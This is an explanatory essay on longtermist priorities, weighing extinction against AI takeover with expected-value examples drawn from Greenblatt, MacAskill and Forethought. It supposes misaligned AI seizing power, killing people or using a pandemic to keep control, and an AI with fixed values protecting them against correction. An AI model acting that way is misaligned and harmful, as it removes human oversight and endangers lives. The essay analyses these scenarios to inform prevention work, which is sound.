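John gave an example of why improving the future might matter more than preventing extinction. Suppose there is a 90% chance of extinction, and the best possible future is worth 1,000 times the one we would get by default. If the default future is worth 1, our prospects are worth 0.1. Preventing extinction raises this to 1. Making sure we reach the best future if we survive instead raises it to 10% × 1,000, or 100. John concluded that preventing extinction would have to be ten times easier to deserve priority, but by his numbers it would have to be a hundred times easier.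 Colbourn asked why preventing extinction now would mean losing the best future forever. He also argued that if extinction is likely and near, there won't be time for slower work to have an effect.

The two sides also disagreed about what is feasible. Several voters thought that improving the future mattered more but saw few ways to do it. One voter pointed out that visions of the future that seemed fine a century ago would probably seem bad now, whereas most moral views recommend avoiding extinction. MacAskill replied that work on AI takeover had also looked hopeless a decade earlier, and that he had been wrong to doubt it.

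Since then, people who care most about the distant future seem to have moved towards MacAskill's view. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) suggests that they may be responding to more promising alignment research, rapid AI progress and worries about American government. She also sees plausible social explanations, so she isn't sure how much the shift should change anyone's mind. *Longtermist EA's Hidden Human Bias* (JKM, 2026) goes further and argues that this community overemphasises human survival, despite claiming to be impartial.

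### If people alive today matter most

Anyone who gives most weight to people now alive will judge a takeover by how many of them die and how the survivors live. On this view, a civilisation that replaced humanity would not make up for those deaths.

This can reverse the ranking. A pandemic that causes extinction kills all eight billion people, while a takeover kills about four billion on average if Greenblatt's original estimate is right. Extinction without AI would then be roughly twice as bad, even if the machines' later civilisation were worthless. Takeover could still be worse if the survivors were so miserable that they would rather be dead, but it would be much less bad if they were comfortable on their reserve.

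Greenblatt says in the Redwood Research notes that moderate disagreements about deaths shouldn't change many decisions. He thinks that, on typical views, you should probably act much the same whether you expect a takeover to kill 25% or 90% of people, and whether you think its chance of causing extinction is 10% or 90%. Even without extinction, humans would lose power and the future would probably be much less good.

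His claim is most convincing for someone who cares about the distant future, because a takeover causes most of the same loss whether the AI kills people or spares them. It also holds for many choices that are only about AI. A plan that halves the chance of takeover halves the expected deaths from it, whatever share of people a takeover would kill.

It holds less well for someone choosing between AI and other dangers. Suppose there is a 10% chance of takeover and a 3% chance of a pandemic that kills everyone. The pandemic causes 240 million expected deaths. The takeover causes 200 million if it would kill 25% of people and 720 million if it would kill 90%. Someone who cared only about these deaths, and could remove only one risk, would remove the pandemic risk under the 25% estimate and the takeover risk under the 90% estimate.

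People who care about the present also have reasons to prevent extinction that don't depend on any theory about the far future. MacAskill notes that the US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, lowering the chance of a disaster that kills every American by a tenth of a percentage point is worth over $1 trillion. Others in the symposium doubted that a figure meant for small trade-offs is much use for judging extinction, and MacAskill doesn't expect governments to spend that much. But he thinks far more people will want to prevent extinction than to slightly improve a misaligned AI's civilisation, so an extra donation might do more good if it funded the second.

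Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, wants to improve the lives of people who will exist, including those in the distant future, rather than create more happy people. On his view, preventing extinction benefits the billions who would otherwise die, but it doesn't benefit future people by bringing them into existence. But if trillions of future people will exist anyway, he wants their lives to go well, and they could far outnumber us. MacAskill objected that almost anything we do changes who will be born, so we can't make things better for particular future people. Aliens are an exception, because our actions don't affect which aliens come to exist, and we could benefit them by leaving them resources. On St Jules's view, the AI's expansion might therefore be bad partly because it took resources from beings who would have existed anyway.

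Some people who give most weight to suffering don't consider extinction itself bad. One voter in the *Discussion Thread* expected the far future to be worse than nothing on average, and argued that preventing extinction only makes that future more likely. They still opposed causing extinction, because it would break good rules such as not killing people. For someone with this view, the most important thing about a takeover is whether the AI would create large numbers of suffering minds.

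### Which work does each view favour?

An invented example shows how much the four tasks could differ. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a lasting takeover, which would leave a future worth 0.1, and an 80% chance that humans run a future worth 1. The expected value is 0.82. Suppose also that a replacement civilisation would have the same prospects, but there is a 25% chance that none would appear.

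| Change | Gain in expected value |
|---|---|
| The chance of extinction without AI falls by one percentage point | About 0.002 |
| The chance of takeover falls by one percentage point | 0.009 |
| The AI-run future becomes worth 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 0.02 |
| The human-run future becomes 5% better | 0.04 |

The table doesn't show how hard each change would be. Nobody knows how to make the whole human future 5% better, while lowering the chance of a pandemic by one percentage point may be practical. But someone who considered only extinction would ignore the two largest gains.

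**Preventing takeover.** Anyone who expects the AI's civilisation to be much worse than ours should want to stop it from taking power. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, distinguishes several ways to do this. Developers can make an AI corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it, or control it so that it couldn't do harm even if it tried. They can also give it goals that ruling the world would barely advance, or offer it better options than rebellion, such as payment for its work. All of these also help people alive today, so preventing takeover is a good choice under many of the views above.

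Someone who thinks a takeover may happen anyway, and who cares most about people now alive, might work on reducing the number of deaths it would cause. Greenblatt notes that some measures could save lives without stopping AIs from eventually gaining control. Better defences against engineered diseases are a natural example, because a rogue AI might use a pandemic to gain or keep power. They would also help against human terrorists. For someone who cares only about the distant future, saving lives during a successful takeover achieves much less.

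**Making a misaligned AI's values less bad.** MacAskill suggests that an AI that cared somewhat about people might take over without violence and leave them a flourishing, self-governing society on Earth while it used the resources beyond the solar system. Better values could also lead it to use those resources to build a civilisation that flourished on its own terms, instead of making paperclips or torturing simulated enemies.

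Ideally, he would like an AI that is unsure what is right and wants to find out. If its way of reasoning about ethics were slightly wrong, it might correct itself, whereas an AI with slightly wrong fixed values would probably protect them. But he doubts that companies will build this, because they want models to give predictable answers and avoid controversy. An AI with nearly good values could also create more suffering than one whose values are far from good.

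**Preventing human-led lock-in.** Even if humans keep control, a dictator or a complacent majority could make bad values permanent. In *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, Bentham's Bulldog expects moral mistakes to destroy more of the future's value than extinction does. People might mistreat vast numbers of digital minds, as they now mistreat farm animals, and then use AI to preserve the institutions responsible.

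To make this less likely, Forethought recommends preventing anyone from making AI systems secretly loyal to one leader, and having armies buy AI from several suppliers. It also recommends laws that expire unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite network, began with an interim agreement and later negotiated a lasting one.

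These aims can conflict. A country with a large lead in AI could slow down to make its systems safer without losing that lead, which would reduce the risk of AI takeover. But it could also become powerful enough to rule everyone else. Similarly, an AI that always obeys its owners is less likely to seize power itself, but an owner could more easily use it to do so.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example of how focusing only on catastrophe can lead to a worse choice. In the example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but its authoritarian rule would permanently make the future 5% less valuable. If extinction is worth 0 and survival without this government is worth 1, creating the government raises the chance of survival from 99% to 100% but lowers the expected value of the future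 from 0.99 to 0.95.

The same paper's calculation includes only the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and the value of the futures that avoid it. Raising the value of an AI-run future from 0.1 to 0.2 may still leave it a catastrophe, and if so, the improvement would not count in the calculation. In the earlier example, the same improvement was worth more than lowering the chance of takeover by two percentage points.
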